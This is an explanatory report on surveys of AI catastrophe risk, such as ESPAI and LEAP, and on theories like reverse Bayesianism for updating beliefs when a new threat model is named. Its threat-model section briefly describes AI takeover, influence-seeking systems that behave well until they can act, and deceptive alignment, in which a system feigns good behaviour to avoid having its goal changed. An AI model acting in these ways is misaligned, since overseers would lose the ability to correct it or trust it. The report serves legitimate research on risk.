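# How estimates of AI catastrophe risk have changed as new threat models were named: the surveys, forecasts and public statements

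## What has been measured, and when the main threat models were named

Since 2012, researchers and forecasters have repeatedly asked groups of people how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause human extinction or a disaster of comparable size. The answers are credences, which are probabilities that express how strongly a person believes a claim. They are rough judgements, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate them.

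Over the same years, writers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, published several new threat models. A threat model, which some writers prefer to call a "risk scenario", describes a way AI could cause a catastrophe. To find out what happens to people's estimates of the total danger when someone describes a new one, we need to know which catastrophe each survey covered and which surveys came before and after each threat model.

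### Which catastrophe

People in the field often share estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of doom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, human extinction or permanent disempowerment, depending on the speaker. Surveys also ask about mass death.

The largest series of surveys on AI catastrophe risk, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), combines extinction and permanent disempowerment in one question. AI Impacts, the research project that runs ESPAI, gives the wording in its methods *FAQ* as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Permanent disempowerment would leave people alive but without control over their future or any way to regain it.

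Existential catastrophe is broader than extinction. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes it as either extinction or damage that cripples civilization beyond recovery. Some definitions also include a future in which humanity survives, perhaps comfortably, but uses AI so badly that it permanently falls far short of what it could have achieved.

Definitions based on mass death set a threshold of deaths and do not require the harm to be permanent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* sets the threshold at the death of more than 10% of the world's population, with one question about a catastrophe from any source and another about a catastrophe that AI directly causes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, uses a far lower threshold for catastrophe of more than a million deaths or, even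 if nobody dies, more than 100 billion US dollars in losses.

One person can truthfully give a different number for each outcome. Suppose she divides the future into possibilities that exclude one another:

- 3%: AI kills everyone.
- 4%: AI systems take permanent control, and people live on under them.
- 2%: humans stay in charge but lock in a badly stunted world that no later generation can repair.
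- 8%: somebody uses AI to start a pandemic that kills a fifth of humanity, after which civilization recovers.
- 83%: none of these happens.

She answers 3% to a question about extinction and 7% to the ESPAI question, which adds disempowerment. Her credence is 9% for existential catastrophe, on the broad definition, and 11% for mass death, the sum of the first and fourth lines. If four surveys had asked her these questions in this order in successive years, she would have seemed more alarmed each year even though her views had not changed.

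Smaller differences in wording have the same effect. One version of the ESPAI question sets a limit of a hundred years and others set none, so a consistent person must give the open-ended version at least as high a probability as the limited one. A separate ESPAI question concerns "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)", which leaves respondents to decide what else is bad enough to count. The cause named in the question also matters. In the discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one reader compared the new figures with an older poll at a conference on global catastrophic risks. That poll covered only human extinction by 2100 from "superintelligent AI", which a respondent might regard as a small part of what could go wrong with AI.

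### The threat models

This report dates the naming of a threat model to the publication that gave the model its common name. The idea itself may be much older. For example, *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) traces the idea of machines taking control to Samuel Butler in 1863 and Alan Turing in 1951.

The modern takeover scenario comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (July 2014). In it, a single AI system improves quickly until it is more capable than all its human opponents combined. It then takes control of the world to pursue goals that differ from human ones. The book also describes other scenarios, but readers remember this one.

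Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described two slower scenarios in the essay "What failure looks like" (March 2019). In the first, AI systems become very good at producing whatever people can measure, such as profits or reported satisfaction, and institutions pursue those measures while people gradually lose the ability to get what they care about. In the second, training happens to favour systems that seek influence. These systems behave well while they are weak, and then some shock sets off a chain of failures from which humans cannot recover.

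In June 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues published *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which concerns how an AI system might acquire the wrong goal. Developers choose how to score a system and adjust it until it scores well, but they do not choose the internal process that produces the score. That process may itself search for actions that serve some goal, which could be any goal that went together with high scores during training. In the worst case, called deceptive alignment, a system with the wrong goal understands its situation well enough that it would have reason to score well for as long as a bad score would lead its developers to change that goal. It could pursue the goal later, once they could no longer change it.

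Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system, without any deceit, learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but differs from it in new conditions, where the system's skills still work. In the standard example, researchers trained a game-playing program on levels where a coin always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the program ran competently past it to the right-hand wall. Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues circulated this work in May 2021 under the label "objective robustness" and later adopted the present name. A paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues in October 2022 extended the idea to other kinds of system.

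Two papers named further threat models in 2025. *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies and states serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in those roles, the pressure to serve them weakens, and humans may permanently lose influence without any AI system seizing power. *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April by Tom Davidson and colleagues, argues that AI systems able to do the work of soldiers and officials would remove a check on people who want to take over a country. Such people have always needed many others to cooperate, and refusals have often stopped them.

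Some of these accounts describe new routes to disaster, while others explain how a known route could occur. Gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups are new routes that do not require a rogue AI. Learned optimization and goal misgeneralization explain how AI systems could come to have the wrong goals, which both Bostrom's scenario and Christiano's second story require. Someone who finds such an explanation convincing has reason to think a known route is more likely, even without adding a new one.

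### What a new danger could do to the total

Learning of a new route to AI catastrophe need not raise a person's estimate of the total risk. Suppose a man puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 10%, made up of 6% for a sudden takeover and a residual 4% for routes he cannot describe. He then reads about a new route and gives it 2%. He could take that 2% from the residual, which would leave his total at 10%.

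If he had never imagined anything like the new route and his residual was for other things, his total rises from 10% to 12%. If the residual already covered this sort of route, he moves 2 of its 4 points to the new route and stays at 10%. He also stays at 10% if he decides that the new disaster would strike first in some of the futures where he had expected a takeover, because the points for those futures move from takeover to the new route.

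His total can also fall. His residual may have rested on a vague impression that experts knew of a second strong scenario. If he reads that scenario and finds a weak step in it, he might give it 1% and cut the rest of his residual to 1%, which lowers his total to 8%. He may also lower his total because he thinks naming a danger attracts people who work to prevent it.

A threat model can also come with evidence. The coin experiment described a possibility and showed it happening in a small system. A reader who then raised their estimate of the risk might have been responding to the idea, the demonstration or both, and we can't tell which from the new estimate alone.

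### Which comparisons the studies permit

ESPAI is a repeated cross-section, a survey that puts the same questions to a fresh sample each time. AI Impacts writes to every author it can reach from a set of leading AI publication venues. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions that year were identical to those of 2016 and 2022. Readers can therefore compare a group's typical answer at two dates, but they cannot tell whether any individual changed their mind, because the average also moves when the group's membership changes (a composition effect). AI Impacts widened its pool from two venues to six in 2023, which could have produced such an effect. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, checked for one and found that respondents from the old and new venues held similar opinions.

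A panel survey questions the same people more than once, which shows how individuals' answers change. The main example is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year study. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the eighth wave, panelists returned for the first time to a question they had answered in the summer of 2025. Panels also have weaknesses, because members drop out and those who stay spend more time thinking about AI than the people they represent.

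*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), one of the shortest panels, surveyed an audience at Harvard University before and after an evening event about AI risk. It adapted its first question from ESPAI, but the two sets of answers are not directly comparable because the audience had chosen to attend and came from a different population. The adapted question also added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded" and had respondents choose a range instead of giving a number. There were more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

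In a retrospective report, a person states today what they believed, or how things stood, in the past. For example, ESPAI asks respondents whether progress in their own area was faster in the first or the second half of their time in it. Retrospective reports can cover years when nobody was running a survey, but they depend on memory, and people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were.

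A one-off survey can only compare people at a single moment. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), for example, compares AI experts by how familiar they are with the central ideas of AI safety. A difference between experts who know these ideas and those who don't could mean that the ideas change minds, or that people who are already worried choose to read about them.

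### The dates

Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) began in 2016. Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up in 2019, but much of it can't be used as a second wave. According to *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the team reworded many questions, including the definition of human-level AI, and answers to such questions shift with the wording. The later ESPAI waves came in 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the responses to the 2024 wave.

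Other surveys went to people who work on AI risk. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) covers 135 invited researchers, and Bensinger's *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* (2021) describes a questionnaire sent to about 117 people. In February 2026 the organisers of a meeting of leading figures in the field surveyed the attendees. Separately, the Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, with distinct questions on catastrophe and on extinction.

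The table sets the namings against the fieldwork, meaning the period when people actually gave their answers. Time runs downwards.

| Namings | Fieldwork |
|---|---|
| | 2012 to 2013: Müller and Bostrom |
| July 2014: Bostrom's takeover scenario | |
| | 2016: ESPAI, first wave |
| March 2019: "What failure looks like" | |
| June 2019: learned optimization and deceptive alignment | |
| | 2019: Zhang and colleagues |
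| | August 2020: *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* |
| May 2021 to October 2022: goal misgeneralization | 2021: Bensinger |
| | 12 June to 3 August 2022: ESPAI, second wave |
| | June to October 2022: Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament |
| | 5 to 24 October 2023: ESPAI, third wave |
| | 2024: ESPAI, fourth wave |
| January 2025: gradual disempowerment | |
| April 2025: AI-enabled coups | |
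| | Summer 2025: LEAP, first wave |
| | Late 2025: *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* |
| | February 2026: survey of leading figures in AI safety |
| | 2026: LEAP, ninth wave |

Only ESPAI has answers to nearly the same questions from the same kind of people both before and after any of these threat models were named. "What failure looks like", learned optimization with deceptive alignment, and the first paper on goal misgeneralization all appeared between the first two waves, in 2016 and 2022, so a change between those waves cannot be attributed to any one of them. The second goal misgeneralization paper appeared between the 2022 and 2023 waves, as did ChatGPT and two widely publicized open letters on AI safety. No threat model in the table was named between the 2023 and 2024 waves, so comparing those waves helps show how much answers change without a new naming.

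The 2012 to 2013 questionnaire came before Bostrom's book and the first ESPAI wave came after it, but the two surveys had different questions and respondents.

The two threat models named in 2025 came after the last ESPAI wave and before the first LEAP wave, so neither series has estimates from both before and after. The closest available comparison is between the 2022 tournament and LEAP's ninth wave, since the same institute ran both and both include a question about mass death. However, the institute assembled the two groups of forecasters separately, so any difference between their estimates could come from who was in each group rather than from a change in views.

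## Theories of how beliefs should change when a new possibility is noticed

Someone who reads about a new route to AI catastrophe can raise, keep or lower their estimate of the total risk without plainly making a mistake. Economists and philosophers have asked whether rationality limits how the estimate can change. Their best-known proposal, reverse Bayesianism, constrains the ratios between the probabilities of scenarios the person already knew, but doesn't determine the total risk.

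### Why ordinary updating cannot add a possibility

The standard theory of learning from evidence is Bayesian updating. A person starts with a list of possibilities that exclude one another and gives them probabilities that sum to 100%. When she learns something, she removes the possibilities it rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to 100% again. Her probability for B after learning E is P(B and E) / P(E).

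Suppose Ana gives 90% to a safe outcome, 6% to catastrophe scenario A and 4% to catastrophe scenario B. If she learns that B cannot happen, she divides the other two probabilities by 0.96 so that they total 100%. This gives 93.75% for safety and 6.25% for A. Safety is still fifteen times as probable as A.

Now suppose she reads about scenario C, which had never crossed her mind. The formula requires an earlier probability for C, and she had none. Entering zero does not help, because the formula then returns zero whatever she learns. Coming to consider a new possibility in this way is called awareness growth. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013) built a theory for such cases in *Reverse Bayesianism*. One of their examples is Columbus, who could consider the chances of shipwreck, turning back and reaching India, but not of finding a continent he didn't know existed.

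### Reverse Bayesianism

Under their rule, the relative probabilities of the old possibilities stay the same when a person notices a new one. Write P₀ for her probabilities before and P₁ for her probabilities after. Then for any two old possibilities A and B:

P₁(A) / P₁(B) = P₀(A) / P₀(B)

The old probabilities therefore all shrink by the same factor. If the new possibility gets probability n, the old ones must add up to 1 − n, so each is multiplied by 1 − n. This is the reverse of ordinary updating. If Ana later learned that C was impossible, she would return to exactly her original probabilities.

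Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about how people choose between bets. The important one, which they call awareness consistency, is that noticing new possibilities should not change which of two bets a person prefers if the bets pay the same as each other in every new possibility.

To see how this fixes the ratios, suppose Ana cares only about her average winnings. Before she hears of C, she values a bet that pays $100 if A happens the same as one that pays $150 if B happens, since 6% of $100 and 4% of $150 are both $6. Neither bet pays anything if C happens, so noticing C gives her no reason to prefer one to the other. If she still values them equally, 100 × P₁(A) must equal 150 × P₁(B), so A is still one and a half times as probable as B. Nobody could collect on a bet about human extinction, so for AI risk the bets serve only to make the argument exact.

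The rule does not determine n, the probability of the new possibility. Karni and Vierø admit that this may look like a serious limitation, but they reply that ordinary Bayesian theory has a similar gap, because it does not determine a person's starting probabilities.

### Adding a scenario and splitting the residual

Suppose Ana gives the new catastrophe scenario, C, a probability of 5%. Her other probabilities shrink to 0.95 times their old values, and her total for catastrophe rises from 10% to 14.5%. In general, if the old total is R and the new scenario gets probability n, the total rises by n × (1 − R). Here that is 0.05 × 0.90, or 4.5 percentage points. Anyone who reasons as Ana does must raise their total whenever they give a new catastrophe scenario a probability above zero.

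Ben also starts at 10%, but he gives 3% to A and 1% to B, and leaves a residual of 6% for "other catastrophe". He too gives C 5%, but he takes all of it from the residual because he decides that C is the sort of thing the residual was meant to cover.

| | Ana before | Ana after | Ben before | Ben after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90% | 85.5% | 90% | 90% |
| Scenario A | 6% | 5.7% | 3% | 3% |
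| Scenario B | 4% | 3.8% | 1% | 1% |
| Scenario C | not considered | 5% | not considered | 5% |
| Other catastrophe | none | none | 6% | 1% |
| **Total catastrophe** | **10%** | **14.5%** | **10%** | **10%** |

Ana and Ben both followed reverse Bayesianism, since neither changed the ratios between safety, A and B. They also took the new scenario equally seriously. Yet a survey that recorded only the total would show a large change for Ana and none for Ben. An unchanged total therefore does not by itself show that people ignored the new scenario.

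### A residual that can shrink or grow

In the 2013 theory, people behave as if their list of possibilities were complete. Karni and Vierø (2017), in *Awareness of unawareness*, dropped that assumption and added an item meaning "none of the above". The probability a person gives this item measures her belief that there are possibilities she has not thought of.

In one example, a patient is choosing between an old drug and a new one. She would bet that the new drug is more likely to work, yet she takes the old one because years of use have turned up no hidden side effects. If success and failure were the only outcomes she considered, these choices would contradict each other. They make sense if she also gives some probability to outcomes she cannot describe.

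When such a person makes a discovery, "none of the above" comes to mean none of a longer list. In Karni and Vierø's later model, she keeps the relative probabilities of the possibilities she could already describe, and likewise of those she could not, but probability can shift between the two groups in either direction. As explorers mapped the Earth, fewer regions were left to find, and the sense of ignorance shrank. The discovery of DNA's structure settled some questions but opened many others, so biologists could reasonably think they knew less than they had supposed.

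Ben's total depends heavily on which of these reactions he has. In the table, C stays at 5% and only what he thinks is left to discover changes. Everything in his residual is assumed to be a catastrophe, whereas Karni and Vierø's "none of the above" could also include good outcomes.

| Ben's residual after reading about C | Safe | A | B | C | Total catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows from 6% to 8% | 83.3% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 5% | 16.7% |
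| Stays at 6% | 85.2% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 5% | 14.8% |
| Shrinks to 1% | 90% | 3% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Shrinks to nothing | 91% | 3% | 1% | 5% | 9% |

Statisticians have long studied a version of the question of how much the residual should move. In their version, a naturalist wants the probability that the next animal she catches will belong to a species nobody has seen. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, connects that work to reverse Bayesianism. In one well-known formula, after T catches that include k species, the probability of a new species is (αk + θ) / (T + θ). The number θ reflects how much novelty she expected at the start, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, reflects how much weight she gives to past novelties.

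With θ = 1 and ten animals caught, the probability that the next animal belongs to a new species is 9% if α is 0, however many species the naturalist has found. If α is 0.5, the probability is 14% when all ten animals belong to one species and 27% when they belong to four. A naturalist who uses α = 0.5 therefore takes each new species as a sign that there are more to come. A reader who saw new threat models appear between 2014 and 2025 could reason in the same way. The analogy is loose, because writers go looking for threat models and nobody has yet observed one of the catastrophes. Schipper also shows that this formula preserves the ratios between the probabilities of known species when a new one turns up, while some other coherent ways of forming beliefs about novelty do not.

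Some philosophers doubt that a residual can have a sensible probability, since a person has no information about things she cannot describe. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, rejects this objection and treats all awareness growth as splitting. For example, someone who has never heard of short stories might wonder whether a wrapped book is a novel or a collection of poems. She also leaves room for its being something else, and hearing of short stories lets her pick out one part of that "something else". If de Canson is right, Ben's arithmetic is the normal case. Ana was then overconfident at the start, because she left no probability for other causes and so treated it as certain that only A or B could cause a catastrophe.

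### When the old ratios should change

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may hold in the narrow settings its defenders designed it for. They deny that it holds in general, because a new possibility is sometimes relevant to which of the old ones is true.

In one of their cases, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house one evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning his surprise birthday party, which had not occurred to him. Suppose he had given a probability of 80% to an affair and 16% to their being just warm friends. He might now reasonably give 40% and 56%. He has made no mistake, even though an affair has gone from five times as probable as friendship to less probable.

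Splitting an old possibility can have the same effect. A woman wonders whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy. She then realizes that the language could be easy or hard to follow. She thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so she expects easy language, which she associates with thrillers. She now considers a thriller more likely relative to a comedy than she did before, although she has thought of no new genre.

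Steele and Stefánsson consider three replies:

- The sentence "they are having an affair" may express a different proposition once the man has thought of the party, in which case no old ratio has changed. They call this ad hoc. It would also leave the rule with very little content, since any apparent exception could be explained away by declaring the propositions new.
- The cinema-goer may only be correcting sloppy reasoning, because she already knew what the owner was like. They answer that she had most of what she needed for the inference but had not noticed that films differ in the difficulty of their language.
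- Each case may contain two events. The person first notices the possibility and keeps the old ratios, and then learns something that changes them. They object that the supposed second event has no cause, because no evidence arrives between the two.

The third reply is harder to dismiss for threat models than for surprise parties, because a threat model often comes with arguments or evidence that give readers something further to learn. But accepting the reply makes the rule very hard to test, because a defender can attribute any change in the ratios to this further learning.

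Steele and Stefánsson keep a limited version of the rule, in which the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities stays the same if the new one is not evidence for either over the other. The ratio should change for a reader who is convinced by the previous section's account of learned optimization. That reader should raise the probability of Bostrom's takeover scenario relative to Christiano's story about institutions that chase bad measures, because Christiano's story needs no AI system with a hidden goal. AI-enabled coups fit the rule better, since a coup carried out with obedient machines has little bearing on which of those two older scenarios is more likely.

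### Two cases with the same numbers

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, raises a different problem. It rests on two stories that start with identical probabilities and should end differently. (The 20% in each is added here to make the comparison concrete.)

In the first story, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat. Someone is singing in the shower, and you give 50% to the landlord and 50% to Bob. Bob is the only tenant you know of, so your probability that the singer is a tenant is also 50%. Then it occurs to you that the singer may be another tenant, and you give that 20%. The natural result is 40% for the landlord, 40% for Bob and 20% for the other tenant. Your probability that a tenant is singing has risen from 50% to 60%.

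The second story concerns a fair ten-pence coin. You believe the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads and a lion a 50% probability each. You then realise some of these coins show Stonehenge instead, and you give a 20% probability to seeing Stonehenge. Heads should stay at 50%, because a different picture does not make a fair coin land tails more often. The 20% comes entirely from the probability of a lion, which drops to 30%.

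Reverse Bayesianism fails in both stories if you apply it to every old proposition at once. "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" began with equal probabilities, so they would have to stay equal, which leaves no probability that the singer is the other tenant. You therefore have to choose which ratios to keep, and you can't base that choice on the starting probabilities because they are the same in both stories.

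Estimates of AI catastrophe have the same structure. Safety corresponds to the landlord or heads, catastrophe to a tenant or tails, and the familiar scenarios to Bob or the lion. If Ana reached 10% by adding up the routes she could think of, she is like the guest in the flat, and a new route should raise her total. If she reached 10% from a general judgement, such as one about what happens when one group becomes much more capable than another, her total is like the chance of tails. A new route then only divides that total differently, so her estimate can stay at 10% even if she never thought she had a residual.

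Mahtani concludes that people have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. If the singer turned out to be another tenant, you would be mildly surprised on a first visit to what looks like shared accommodation, but astonished if you had known Bob and his landlord for years. You had not thought of another tenant in either case, so the difference must come from something already in your mind.

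Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies by dividing awareness growth into two stages. A person first revises the set of possibilities they consider, then extends their probabilities to the new set. On this view, Mahtani's stories show that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule such as reverse Bayesianism for the second. This clarifies where the rule applies, but a survey researcher would still need to know how each respondent arrived at their total.

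### New possibilities that come with evidence

People often notice a possibility and receive evidence about it at the same time. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) gives the example of a patient who knows of three diseases that could explain his symptoms, with probabilities of 1/2 for A, 1/4 for B and 1/4 for C. His doctor then tells him that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that his tests rule out C2. The patient had never given C2 a probability, so he cannot update by simply removing it.

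In Piermont's solution, extended Bayesianism, the patient first divides the old probability of C between its variants, say 1/8 each. He then removes C2 and rescales the rest, which gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1. A is still twice as probable as B, but C, which was as probable as B, is now half as probable as B.

The 1/8 is the patient's own guess, which an observer would never see. Piermont therefore states a condition that uses only the probabilities before and after. If the evidence contradicts no part of either of two old possibilities, the ratio of their probabilities must stay the same. If it contradicts part of only one, the ratio can change only in favour of the other. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) took a similar step in a version of the original theory where a discovery can also rule out some of the old possibilities.

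Sometimes the evidence rules out part of every possibility on the old list. The person's new beliefs are then almost unrestricted, except that anything they had thought impossible must stay impossible. Piermont compares this to a paradigm shift, and some AI threat models may come close to it. For example, the coin experiment on goal misgeneralization bears on how far developers can trust any system that behaved well in training. A reader could use it to reassess the probabilities of the safe outcome and most of the catastrophe scenarios together. If the ratios between those probabilities changed, that would not show that the reader had reasoned badly.

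### What a test has to measure

The rule is easiest to check when the new possibility clearly has no bearing on the old ones. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2020) describes an urn that holds 50 black and 50 white marbles, to which someone then adds an unknown number of red ones. Black and white must remain equally probable, however many red marbles are added. Becker and colleagues tested the rule in the laboratory by comparing the ratios between people's stated probabilities before and after a surprise.

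For AI risk, a researcher would need to ask each person for their probabilities of the safe outcome, every old scenario and the residual, using the same wording before and after the person learns of the new scenario. The second time, the researcher would also need to ask for the probability of the new scenario. The answers for the old scenarios show whether the ratios held, and the residual distinguishes people like Ben from people who gave the new scenario no weight. The researcher should also ask whether the person had already thought of the new scenario, because if they had, there may have been no awareness growth to study.

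Group averages are not enough to test reverse Bayesianism, even when the same people answer both times. Suppose one person gives 8% to A and 2% to B, and another gives 1% to A and 4% to B. The averages are 4.5% and 3%. The first person then gives C 20% and scales the rest down, to 6.4% for A and 1.6% for B. The second gives C 0% and keeps the same estimates for A and B. The averages are now 3.7% and 2.8%, so their ratio has fallen from 1.5 to about 1.3, although each person followed reverse Bayesianism exactly.

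The expected changes can also be very small. Ana's probability for scenario A falls from 6% to 5.7%, so if she answers in whole percentages, she will write 6 both times. A test would need more precise answers, or a new scenario to which people give a much larger share of their probability.

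## Repeated surveys of machine learning researchers

The surveys of AI researchers cannot properly test reverse Bayesianism because they recorded total risk without the probabilities of separate scenarios, and nearly all of them sampled new people each time. They can still show whether researchers' typical estimate moved while writers were naming new threat models. The median answer to the longest-running question was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but other questions in the same surveys suggest that estimates were less stable than this.

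### Who answered

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. They asked respondents to assume that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average, respondents gave 18% to the worst outcome, "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

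That average depended heavily on the mix of groups, because it was 24% among people from the general intelligence conferences and 8% among the most cited authors. A second survey with a larger share of the most cited authors would have produced a lower average even if nobody had changed their mind.

Later surveys drew on a more uniform population, researchers with papers at NeurIPS and ICML. These are the two leading conferences on machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. ESPAI first surveyed this group in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported a 2019 follow-up that drew on the same two conferences. In 2022 Grace and colleagues contacted a random half of the group, because another survey team was contacting the other half. In 2023 they contacted every researcher they could reach with a paper at any of six venues.

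| Survey | Population | Invitations | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012 to 2013 | Four groups of experts | 549 | 170 | 31% |
| ESPAI, May to June 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML authors of 2015 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues, September to October 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors of 2018 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
| ESPAI, June to August 2022 | Half of the NeurIPS and ICML authors of 2021 | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
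| ESPAI, October 2023 | Authors of 2022 at six venues | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |

The 2019 figures leave out a smaller group of people who had taken part in 2016. A technical error removed some questions from part of the 2019 survey, so Zhang and colleagues sent a corrected version in March 2020.

The count of 2023 invitations excludes 1,607 addresses that bounced. Before the main mailing, Grace and colleagues tried the survey on two small groups and offered $50 to only one of them. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. Of those who started the survey in 2023, 95% finished, compared with 73% in 2022.

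The comparison across waves by Grace and colleagues ends with 2023, so it does not cover the 2024 wave.

### The median for "extremely bad"

ESPAI respondents also assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, but the definition is more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's. It requires that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents then divide 100% among five outcomes that run from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The medians for the two extremes, from Grace and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, are:

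| Outcome | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 2% | 5% | 5% |

Most respondents in 2019 were judging a different technology, so that year's 2% should not be read as a temporary drop in worry. Zhang and colleagues asked their new sample about "human-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This definition leaves up to a tenth of those tasks to people and does not require the machines to be cheaper. Respondents may reasonably see less danger in such machines than in ones that beat humans at everything.

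In 2019, Zhang and colleagues gave people from the 2016 survey the old definition again and combined their answers about AI's impact with those of the new sample, for a total of 373 respondents. Only 84 people from 2016 replied to the 2019 survey, so at least 289 of the 373 (77%) must have used the new definition. Nobody knows what the median would have been if everyone had used the old one.

The steady 5% in the other three surveys is also weaker evidence than it looks. A median is the middle answer, and people tend to choose round numbers such as 1%, 5% and 10% for small probabilities, so many can change their answers without changing the median. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of 10% or more. If about a dozen of the 559 respondents had moved from 5% to 10%, the median would have doubled. In 2023 the share at 10% or more fell to 38%, and the median was still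 5%.

The median probability for "extremely good" fell by half between 2016 and 2022. Each of the five medians is the middle answer for one outcome. The medians come from different people and need not add up to 100%, so they do not show whether people shifted that probability to a worse outcome.

### Two questions that disagree about the trend

Respondents to the later waves also gave a single probability for extinction or permanent disempowerment, without dividing 100% among several outcomes or assuming that high-level machine intelligence would exist. Each respondent who received the question saw only one of its several versions. The means and medians below are from Grace and colleagues.

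| What respondents estimated | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 | Median, each year | Answers, 2022 and 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome of high-level machine intelligence | 14% | 9% | 5% | 559 and 2,704 |
| Extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances" | 15.7% | 16.2% | 5% | 149 and 1,321 |
| Extinction or disempowerment from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 20.5% | 19.4% | 10% | 162 and 661 |
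| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances "within the next 100 years" | new in 2023 | 14.4% | 5% | 655 in 2023 |

In the year of ChatGPT and the two open letters on AI safety, the mean fell by more than a third in the first row but rose slightly in the second. The first row alone would suggest that researchers became much less worried. Both rows come from the same survey, which randomly assigned respondents to versions of the extinction question, so the rows are unlikely to differ because one group was more optimistic. The second row had only 149 answers in 2022, though, so a moderate change in either direction could have gone undetected.

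The levels in the two rows are as hard to reconcile as the trends. Extinction and permanent disempowerment are surely "extremely bad", and AI seems more likely to cause them if machines outperform people at every task. The mean in the first row should therefore be at least as high as the second, but in 2023 it was 7 points lower.

The form of the questions may explain some of the gap between them. A respondent who divides probability among five outcomes has to consider good and neutral ones, while someone asked only about extinction may think only about how it could happen. That could explain a constant gap, but not its growth from about 2 points to 7 in a year. The change in the survey's completion rate may have contributed, since the extinction question came near the end and more than a quarter of the 2022 respondents had dropped out before finishing.

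Over the same period, researchers came to expect high-level machine intelligence much sooner. Their combined forecast gave it an even chance of existing by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. They had noticed the year's progress, but none of the median estimates of catastrophe in the table rose.

### What happens when the question names a cause

The second and third rows of the table differ only in the cause they name. Human extinction from losing control of advanced AI is one kind of human extinction caused by AI advances, so a consistent person cannot give it a higher probability than the general question. Yet the median answer to the question about control was 10% in both years, while the median for the general question was 5%.

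Respondents received their version of the question at random, so the two groups should have held similar views, and the difference in their answers must come from the wording or from chance. In 2023 the means differed by 3.2 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of this size less than 1% of the time. In 2022 they differed by 4.8 points in the same direction.

Answers differed less between the 2022 and 2023 surveys than between the two wordings of the question. From 2022 to 2023, the mean for the general question rose by 0.5 percentage points and the mean for the question about control fell by 1.1, while both medians stayed the same. An organisation that asked one version in 2022 and the other in 2023 would have reported that the median risk had doubled or halved, depending on which it asked first.

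The doubled median exaggerates the effect because answers cluster on round numbers, which is also why the median hides other changes. In 2023, 51% of people who saw the question about control answered 10% or more, compared with 47% of those who saw the general question. That difference of four percentage points was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

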